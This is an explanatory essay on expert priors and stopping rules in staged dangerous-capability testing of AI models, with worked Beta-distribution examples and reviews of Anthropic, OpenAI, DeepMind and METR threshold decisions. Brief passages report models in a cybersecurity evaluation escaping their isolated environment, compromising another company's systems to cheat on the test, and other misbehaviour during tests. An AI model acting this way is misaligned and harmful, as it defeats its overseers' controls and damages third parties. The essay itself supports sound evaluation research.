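# Expert priors and stopping rules in staged tests of dangerous AI capabilities

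## Staged capability tests, priors and stopping rules

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or models that carry out AI research without people. The companies that build the most capable models run such tests before release, usually in stages, which is called staged evaluation. Cheap automated tests come first. Tests with human specialists and volunteers cost far more, so they come later and only for some models. After each stage, someone has to decide whether to continue testing or stop. Testing can stop only once there is a conclusion about whether to release the model, restrict it, or hold it back.

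Before testing begins, the people who decide usually know how the previous model did and roughly how much more effort went into the new one, and they can ask experts. Bayesian statistics lets them write down what they believe as a probability distribution, called a prior, and combine it with the test results as they come in. A stopping rule, fixed in advance, determines when testing ends and with what conclusion. Drug researchers already run some clinical trials this way. As far as public documents show, no AI developer runs the whole procedure formally, though parts of it appear in practice under other names.

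### What the tests measure

The worry behind a test is usually broad, so testers have to turn it into something they can measure. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of the fear that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. The model might supply technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents, and it might help a bad actor plan their use. A biology benchmark (a standard set of scored questions) is relevant to the first risk. For the second, testers can check whether people draft a plan faster with the model than without it.

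According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A high score alone does not show this. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but a reader without centrifuges still can't enrich uranium. The same explanation is more useful to a state that already has the engineers and factories, so a test result means little unless the testers specify which users they have in mind.

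Developers' own policies set out what happens after a test result. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers that had published such a policy by April 2026 and describes the policies as nested if-then commitments. Each names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer might limit access to verified users if a model crosses a lower threshold, and might withhold it from public release if it crosses a high one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns.

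The most serious mistake here is a false clearance, which means declaring a model below the threshold when it is at or above it. The harm depends partly on how the model is released. A company that serves a model from its own computers can later tighten the filters or switch the model off, but nobody can recall published weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone may have copied them.

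### Why the cheap tests come first

Automated tests give the model questions or tasks and score its answers with little human labour. LAB-Bench, which Zhang describes, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. A test from the biosecurity group SecureBio has 322 troubleshooting problems written by PhD-level virologists. Other tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, such as solving a series of hacking exercises.

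The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, explains how such tests lead to more demanding ones. The developer first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker, testing can end there, within days. Otherwise, the developer looks for bottlenecks, the missing skills that specialists believe now stop most would-be attackers. Laboratory technique is the usual example. This stage typically takes a few days to a couple of weeks. It requires harder automated tests and often expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. If no bottleneck seems to remain, the developer can run a human uplift trial, which simulates a large part of the attack with human participants, some with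 access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift.

Whether a model moves on to the next step depends mainly on how close it seems to the threshold and how well benchmark scores are thought to predict real ability. Some developers also decide in advance that a certain increase in scores, or a certain amount of time, will trigger fuller testing, however far the model seems from the threshold. In practice, the steps don't follow a strict sequence, and developers run different tests in parallel or go back and forth between them. The Forum thinks uplift trials are so expensive that it may be better to run them occasionally, to assess the whole field, than to run one for each release.

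Later stages are worth running partly because red-teaming leaves a gap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that an exercise tends to end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search. The stronger reason is that results can differ between stages. Zhang reports a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. CSIS cites another in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of AI help on completing the multi-stage work.

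Writing a protocol and carrying it out are different skills, and a developer who stopped after the written tests would have been more worried than the laboratory result warranted. But the laboratory result deserves only limited weight, because the participants used models from mid-2025, which are well behind current ones, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect.

More testing also carries risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, obtaining information that helped them cheat on the test.

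The Forum reports that developers typically skip these assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. That expectation is in effect a strong prior, because it replaces the entire test programme with only some light screening to support it.

### Updating a success rate

Language models produce their output partly at random, so a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Its success rate on that task, written θ (theta), is the true share of attempts in which it succeeds. A single run does not reveal this rate. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, put 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. With the randomness switched off, it refused 98 of them. When they ran each request repeatedly with the randomness on, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above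 95% was 94.

Nobody observes θ directly. A prior spreads probability over its possible values before the tests. Bayes' rule then reweights each value according to how well it predicted what happened, and the result is the posterior, the distribution for θ after the tests:

posterior(θ) ∝ probability of the results given θ × prior(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance for companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), distinguishes informative priors, which bring outside information into the analysis, from noninformative ones, which express general uncertainty. An informative prior can change the conclusion, which is both the reason to use one and the problem with doing so.

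For a success rate the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Suppose the model succeeds k times in n independent attempts. The probability of that is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents:

θ^(a+k−1) × (1−θ)^(b+n−k−1)

The posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(a+k, b+n−k), so updating only requires adding the successes to a and the failures to b. The result is the same whether the attempts arrive one at a time or all together, so a tester can recalculate after every attempt, as Kher and colleagues do.

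Ji (2026) calls a and b pseudo-counts in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* because they behave like counts. Their sum, a+b, is the effective sample size, or the number of test attempts that the prior counts for. The average of the distribution is a/(a+b). An expert can therefore give an opinion as two numbers, a best guess and the number of attempts it should count for. *Bayesian Power-Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows the conversion, which is a = mp and b = m(1−p) for a guess p that counts for m attempts. An expert who says "about 2.5%, and count that as 40 attempts" has described Beta(1,39).

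Experts may not realise how strong a claim they are making when they state a prior. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, which deals with very rare diseases, recommends showing experts their opinion as an equivalent number of observations. The modest-sounding "I'm fairly confident" might become "I'm as confident as if I had watched forty attempts", which would prompt people to ask what the expert has actually watched.

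The flat prior, Beta(1,1), is at the other end. It treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has an effective sample size of 2. *Evaluation of a multi-arm multi-stage Bayesian design*, a study of drug-selection trials for blood cancers, used flat priors so that the data would outweigh any excessive optimism about the new treatments. For language models, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) allows either a flat prior or one that includes earlier evidence about the model's performance.

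### A running example

Suppose a developer's policy sets the capability threshold at θ = 5% for one task, such as breaking into a realistic practice network without human help. The developer, the panel and the figures are invented, and the figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A 5% success rate can still be a threat, because an attacker can usually try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five tries, 64% in twenty, and more than 99% in a hundred. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better match the time and money an attacker has, and developers often leave that question open in their policies.

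The developer wants to know the probability that θ exceeds 5%. Kher and colleagues calculate the same kind of quantity from the cumulative Beta distribution. Most people would use software for this, but a pocket calculator is enough when a = 1. The density of Beta(1,b) is b × (1−θ)^(b−1), and the area under it to the right of 5% is 0.95^b.

Now a panel of experts looks at the model's training and its predecessors and is reassured. Its opinion is the panel prior, Beta(1,39), which has a mean of 2.5%. Under this prior, the probability that θ exceeds the 5% threshold is 0.95^39, or 13.5%. Under the flat prior it is 0.95^1, or 95%, because most of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 5%. So the flat prior is hardly neutral here. The FDA notes that priors meant to be uninformative can put weight on values that everyone knows to be unlikely, and a 90% success rate at a task that earlier models could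 barely do would be one of those.

Suppose the stopping rule is to clear the model once the probability that θ exceeds 5% drops below 5%. The first 5% is the success rate above which the model counts as dangerous, and the second is the chance of being wrong that the developer tolerates. The probability that θ exceeds the threshold then changes as follows.

| Results so far | Panel prior, Beta(1,39) | Flat prior, Beta(1,1) |
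|---|---|---|
| No attempts yet | 13.5% | 95.0% |
| 0 successes in 10 | 8.1% | 56.9% |
| 0 successes in 20 | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| 0 successes in 58 | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| 1 success in 20 | 19.9% | 71.7% |

If the model keeps failing, a developer who uses the panel prior can stop after 20 attempts, while one who uses the flat prior needs 58. The gap of 38 attempts equals the difference between the priors' effective sample sizes, 40 and 2. Updating the flat prior on 38 consecutive failures gives Beta(1,39), which is the panel prior. A developer who adopts the panel prior is therefore acting as though it had already run 38 attempts and the model had failed them all.

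The FDA suggests comparing a prior's effective sample size with the size of the planned trial, or with the total of the two. Here the prior has an effective sample size of 40 attempts and the test adds 20, so two thirds of the information behind the clearance comes from opinion.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a single success. The calculation gains a term (for Beta(2,b) the probability is 0.95^(b+1) + (b+1) × 0.05 × 0.95^b), and identical results give 19.9% under the panel prior and 71.7% under the flat prior. Neither allows clearance, but a reader might still conclude from the first figure that the model is probably fine and from the second that it probably isn't. If the developer continues and sees no further success, the panel prior permits clearance after 54 attempts in all and the flat prior after 92, so the gap is still 38. The opinion in a fixed prior of this kind keeps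 the same weight whatever the test results, though it becomes a smaller share of the total as attempts accumulate.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If one missing tool caused all twenty failures, they are not twenty separate pieces of evidence. Kher and colleagues make a related simplification by treating the rates for different prompts as independent, which they call a practical starting point.

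### What the saved attempts are worth

Thirty-eight attempts at an automated task may require little more than computing time, in which case it makes more sense to run them than to argue about priors. In a human uplift trial, 38 more observations can mean 38 more volunteers, each needing supervision and laboratory space. Expert opinion therefore becomes more appealing in the later stages of testing. The FDA observes that a design is more sensitive to the prior when the sample is small, or when an early look at the data makes it effectively small, so expert opinion also has more influence in those stages. The agency warns that a prior that is too informative can overwhelm the data, whatever the results.

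If the panel is wrong and θ is exactly 5%, all 20 attempts under the panel prior will fail 36% of the time, and the developer will then clear a model that has reached the threshold. Under the flat prior, with its 58 attempts, this happens about 5% of the time. If θ is 10%, double the threshold, the developer still clears the model 12% of the time after 20 attempts, compared with 0.2% after 58.

The experts may still be right, and they may have excellent grounds. If they are, the extra 38 attempts delay a harmless model and occupy specialists who could have been testing a more dangerous one. The FDA makes the same point about drugs, noting that a trial that leaves out good information has to be larger than necessary. But a developer that relies on its panel saves the time and money, while much of the harm if the panel is wrong falls on people outside the company, who had no part in choosing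 the experts or in deciding that their opinion should count for 40 attempts rather than 10. The open questions are when opinion may replace tests and who bears the risk if it is wrong.

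## How developers now judge whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its release decisions in system cards, long documents that it publishes with each model. Its recent judgements on chemical and biological weapons are useful for identifying the unstated priors and stopping rules in current practice, because the company sets out much of its evidence and then reaches a conclusion without using a fixed formula.

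### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for these weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to produce and use a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In September 2026 the company released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, which has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

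Testers can't measure this with a single success rate like the one in the running example, because a world-leading specialist does many kinds of work over a long project. They have to combine results from smaller tests with the opinions of people who have used the model.

Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated how useful it had been. The scale ran from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed. Two found it as helpful as its predecessor, Mythos 5, and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. With only three chemists, it's hard to know whether the third was unlucky, used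 the model badly or was a stricter judge.

A planning exercise gave a more worrying result. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, which sounds close to the definition of CB-2. But the specialists had PhDs and were not among a handful of world leaders, and five teams are too few to show that a gap has closed.

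Then there were the automated tests, for which Anthropic had defined marks of "notable capability".

| Test | Threshold it concerns | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
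| Analysing and designing genetic sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the mark |
| Predicting properties of viral sequences | CB-2 | A specialised protein model used alone | Above the mark |

Mythos 5.1 passed these marks on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic still placed it below CB-2. The decision is consistent because Anthropic regards passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for reaching CB-2. A model that did badly would lack something a weapon designer needs, but one that does well may still lack something else. The marks therefore work as a stopping rule only for low scores, which could justify ending the tests and judging the model to be below CB-2. After a high score, the experts still have to decide.

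The deciding factor was a set of weaknesses that people noticed while working with the model. It rarely produced a new idea, went along with poor questions instead of challenging them, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and drew up plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Anthropic considers these failings disqualifying but doesn't specify how much they would have to shrink to change that judgment.

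Anthropic tests several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. The experts generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic suspects that this snapshot had somewhat worse judgement than the released model. Poor judgement is the main reason for clearing the model, so this difference would bias the result towards clearance. Anthropic says it readily sees similar weaknesses in the final version, but that the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence. It holds its overall conclusion "with some uncertainty" and gives no probability.

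### What a new model inherits

Anthropic barely needed the new tests to decide how to treat Mythos 5.1 under the CB-1 threshold. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes that threshold. But it had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, as a precaution, and Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable, so Anthropic gives it the same status and safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reasons the same way in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, where he assumes that the new model is strictly more capable for these purposes. This is a very strong prior, since the conclusion stayed the same even though the biology reviewers who had tried both models rated the newer one equal or lower.

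A prior of this kind is fairly safe, because if it is wrong, the result is unnecessary protection. Inheriting a clearance from an earlier model is riskier. Anthropic's argument on CB-2 rests largely on the claim that Mythos 5.1 does not significantly improve on the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5. But when Anthropic cleared Mythos 5 in June, it called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", so the September decision builds on a doubtful one. And if developers always compare a model with its immediate predecessor, several modest gains in a row can add up to a large one that no single comparison would reveal. In the running example, inheriting a clearance would be like counting an older model's failed attempts as the new model's.

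Beliefs carried over from earlier assessments also affect how much developers test. Like other developers, Anthropic may skip uplift trials and other expensive work for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This informal stopping rule relies on cheaper tests and experience with earlier models, which may miss an ability that an uplift trial would find.

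Sometimes a test stops being useful because models do too well on it. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied more on its staff's daily experience with the model and on a general index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on that index, against 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so the order of the three models is uncertain. Anthropic reads the scores as a continuation of the recent trend, and the scores support that reading better than they support any claim about what a particular model can do.

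When a developer applies the same belief to successive models, it can also turn out to be wrong for all of them at once. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5, it argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits, so the risk of its acting against its developers' intentions was still "very low". In August the company raised the rating to "low" after disclosures of incidents of models misbehaving during cybersecurity tests. It thought its original arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but was less sure of them.

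### Objections from outside

Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. But they were concerned that Anthropic's conclusion relied heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and they wanted a larger panel before anyone used the method on stronger models.

The absence of any 4s, the top rating, is reassuring, but a small panel would quite often miss a minority of experts who had seen something important. If a fifth of all suitable experts would give a model a 4, a panel of ten chosen at random would still include none of them about 11% of the time.

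The reviewers also objected to the computing budget. In the test of sequence analysis and design, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results suggest that the budget matters. In a second version of the test, the model had up to 24 hours, two million tokens, and eight earlier attempts to study, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The budget and the examples changed together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the budget, but the first version clearly did not show the most the model could do.

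Finally, they asked why no independent body had checked the chemical and biological assessment. Outside specialists had taken part in the red-teaming and graded some of the work, but that is not the same as examining the unpublished evidence and publishing an independent conclusion. For the AI research assessment, Anthropic had at least given an outside organisation access to the model before release and published that organisation's findings.

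### What changed with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version in November 2026 and again judged that it had not reached CB-2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable was again released to all users, with biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations could apply for access to Mythos.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a larger version of the planning exercise, with two scenarios of 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one and fourteen in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, a slightly larger share than the seven of nine for Mythos 5.1. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September.

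However, no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of specialists. Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. The low feasibility scores are a stronger reason to clear the model than the rise in working days saved is to worry, because a plan can take weeks less reading to write and still not work. Even so, the time saved had nearly doubled, and readers cannot tell whether a saving of 30 days, or a feasibility score of 5, would have led to a different decision.

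Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but has the same complaint about the method. He wants to know what result would have triggered the threshold, and he describes the current procedure as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he worries that someone will one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and that a method built for gradual improvement will not catch the jump in advance. With an explicit stopping rule, Anthropic would at least have to say what result would trigger the threshold before it saw any results.

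### When a test cannot rule a capability out

Many results don't establish whether a model has a capability. In the running example, a developer with a flat prior still can't clear the model after it fails 20 times in a row, even though it is then more likely to be below the threshold than above it.

When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it adds the safeguards anyway. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and an internal advisory group can call for deeper tests when the automated ones leave doubt. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High.

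As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework pairs its critical capability levels with lower alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company draws up a response plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on safeguards.

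Under OpenAI's approach, doubt about the present model can be enough to trigger the full safeguards, while a DeepMind alert starts preparations and leaves more to later judgement. DeepMind's approach burdens users less, but it depends on another prior, a forecast of how fast models will improve between tests.

Anthropic's practice varies with the risk. It treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities because it cannot confidently rule them out. It judged Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but restricted their help with sensitive biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run manipulative influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated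 people.

Once Anthropic has put a threshold's safeguards in place as a precaution, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has really crossed that threshold. This saves effort, but it leaves the question open, and later models are given the same status, which nobody has properly tested.

### The commitment to pause

How much a threshold matters depends on what the developer has promised to do when a model crosses it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced the safety measures it had ready. An inconclusive test could therefore have been very expensive for the company.

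Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contains that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the less careful ones would set the pace. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. By September, Anthropic was describing its commitment under the policy as regularly evaluating models against the thresholds and publishing the findings. It may now sell a model that has crossed a threshold if it judges that its safeguards keep the risk low.

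This makes the stopping rule looser, because the same test result can lead to different decisions depending on how well the company thinks its safeguards work. One argument for the change is that a company that must halt its main business after a bad result has a strong motive to interpret doubtful results in its own favor, and a milder consequence weakens that motive. But the change also removes a promise that outsiders could have checked.

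### METR's assessments before release

For Anthropic, the AI evaluation organisation METR assesses a different danger, that AI could take over AI research or greatly speed it up. It often has only limited access to a model, so it combines a few tests of its own with what it already knows.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the set was not hard enough to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR therefore drew on trends among earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It found the results consistent with roughly the expected rate of progress, and concluded that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The task results would also be consistent with faster progress, so this conclusion depended heavily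 on the trends and Anthropic's information, which served as the prior.

METR (2026) said that its assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Its own tests, run over ten working days, supplemented this evidence. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but performed below expert level on open-ended research and on judging arguments. METR gave more weight to the weaker results because it thinks real research depends heavily on judgement where feedback is scarce. It also used a source it could not disclose to become more confident about the model's upper limit, so outsiders cannot tell how much that source contributed.

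METR (2026) used a similar method for Mythos 5.2. It found a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, basing this mainly on the training contest and what Anthropic had reported in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic could review and edit the published text, which METR then approved. Such assessments also do not determine whether a model has crossed the developer's own thresholds. In its summary on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) notes that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of them.

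METR saw far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the findings were more worrying. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

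When Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 on this risk, it said that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. It also cleared Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz disputes that decision. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, the best estimate is just below a doubling and the upper end of the range is well above it, so the evidence does not rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. For CB-1, that kind of doubt was enough for Anthropic to treat its models as over the threshold.

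## Turning expert judgement into a prior, and how accurate it has been

Anthropic and METR mostly describe their expectations for a new model with words such as "probably" and "unlikely", but Bayes' rule requires numbers. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probabilities from experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, where serious accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate. A few groups have tried it on AI, and in biology a later laboratory trial showed how far off the experts had been.

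### From a question to a distribution

The experts first need a measurable quantity to estimate, such as the share of attempts in which the model will break into a particular practice network, given a specified set of tools and computing budget. If they are asked only how good the model is at hacking, they are more likely to imagine different tests.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, questions experts about each quantity. It asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in their range. The answers show how sure each expert is, which a single number would not. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts think about both extremes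 before they settle on a figure.

An analyst can then turn the answers into quantiles, which are the values below which a given share of the probability lies. If an expert is 80% confident in the range, and the analyst splits the remaining 20% evenly between the two ends, the lowest plausible value becomes the 10% quantile and the highest becomes the 90% quantile. Finally, the analyst finds the Beta distribution whose quantiles are closest to these.

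In the running example, one expert might say "between 0.27% and 5.7%, and I'm 80% confident", while another says "between 0.13% and 7.4%, and I'm 90% confident". Both have described the panel prior, Beta(1,39), although the second expert sounds less sure. The second range is wider only because it has to contain more of the probability, so an analyst who ignored the confidence levels would wrongly conclude that the experts disagree.

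Analysts can also misread the best guess. The simple conversion in the running example treats it as the average of the distribution, while Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, the single most likely value. These differ a lot when the distribution is lopsided. If the panel's 2.5% were the mode, the prior would be close to Beta(2,38), with an average of 5%, and the probability that θ exceeds the threshold would be about 41% instead of 13.5%. Most experts probably couldn't say which they had in mind. Analysts can avoid this problem by showing experts the fitted curve and the probability it gives that θ exceeds the threshold, then asking whether they believe it.

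Both SaferAI studies discussed here follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The group then reviews everyone's answers and discusses the largest disagreements. Afterwards, each expert gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree. The organisers then combine the second estimates mathematically.

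### Averaging people who disagree

There is more than one way to combine experts' judgements, and the choice can change a release decision. Suppose the panel in the running example has two members, and one puts the probability that θ exceeds the threshold at 2% while the other puts it at 25%. The obvious method is to average the two, which gives 13.5%.

The other common method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

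log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and 25% has log-odds of −1.10. Their average is −2.50, which converts back to a probability of 7.6%. The table adds two more pairs of experts.

| First expert | Second expert | Average of the probabilities | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 11% | 6.0% | 3.4% |

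In the second row, the first expert's probability is far lower. The average of the probabilities hardly moves, but the average of the log-odds falls by more than nine tenths, because going from 1% to 0.01% is as large a step on the log-odds scale as going from 50% to 1%. Such a large response is sensible if the first expert has excellent grounds for near-certainty, since ordinary averaging discards most of that information. But averaging the log-odds gives just as much weight to an expert who is merely overconfident.

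The third row could be the two experts' posteriors after some failed attempts. In the running example, the developer clears the model once the probability drops below 5%, so it would clear the model if it averaged log-odds and continue testing if it averaged probabilities. If the main worry is a false clearance, averaging probabilities is safer, because the pooled figure can never fall below half the worried expert's estimate. The developer should choose the method before seeing the estimates, so that it can't pick whichever one gives the answer it wants.

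Murray and colleagues in effect average the experts' probabilities. Each run of their simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and uses that expert's values throughout. Over many runs, this produces a mixture of the experts' distributions. If one expert expects a success rate near 1% and another expects 20%, the mixture has a peak near each value. A single Beta distribution fitted to their average answer could put most of its probability near 10%, a rate neither expert expects.

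Equal weighting gives the best and worst forecasters the same influence. Weighting them by past accuracy would be better in principle, but few AI experts have a record of forecasts on similar questions.

### The Cybench pilot

An early attempt at this for AI shows how much discussion between experts can matter. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour online workshop about one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems has to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The workshop's experts estimated the chance if the group had a language model.

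The experts knew nothing about the model except the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read, make a first estimate, discuss it and make a second estimate.

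Seven of the twenty people invited completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misread the question. The other five thought that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the group's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

That last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups that reached different views. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that hacking exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, unlike the messy, connected problems of real malware development.

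In the published estimates for the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours, Group A's three experts started at 40%, 55% and 60%. After discussion, the expert at 40% moved up to 55%, and the group finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. Group B's two experts started at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%. The estimates within each group converged, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to about 25. A developer that had convened only one of these groups would have seen close agreement, at either 33% or nearly 60%, without learning that the other group's experts disagreed.

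With so few people, the split may be partly chance. But it is a good reason not to treat agreement within one panel as evidence that the panel is right, since five experts who have just persuaded one another don't have five independent opinions. Discussion did help in other ways. On the easiest task, one expert went from 75% to 30% after hearing the others, apparently because they had corrected a misunderstanding.

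The questions themselves also caused problems. Participants wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. These problems would matter less if the evidence were closer to what the experts had to estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude from the pilot that more hacking exercises won't help much, and that experts would have to extrapolate less from trials with human participants.

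### SaferAI's fuller method

By December 2025, SaferAI had built a complete risk-modelling method around the same idea, using the four questions and the mixture of experts. It starts with a scenario, such as a criminal group extorting a business, and estimates how many groups would try, how often, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage would follow. Experts review estimates for a world without AI, then estimate how the important numbers would change if the attackers had models that could solve increasingly hard benchmark tasks. A computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting distributions to produce a range for the yearly damage.

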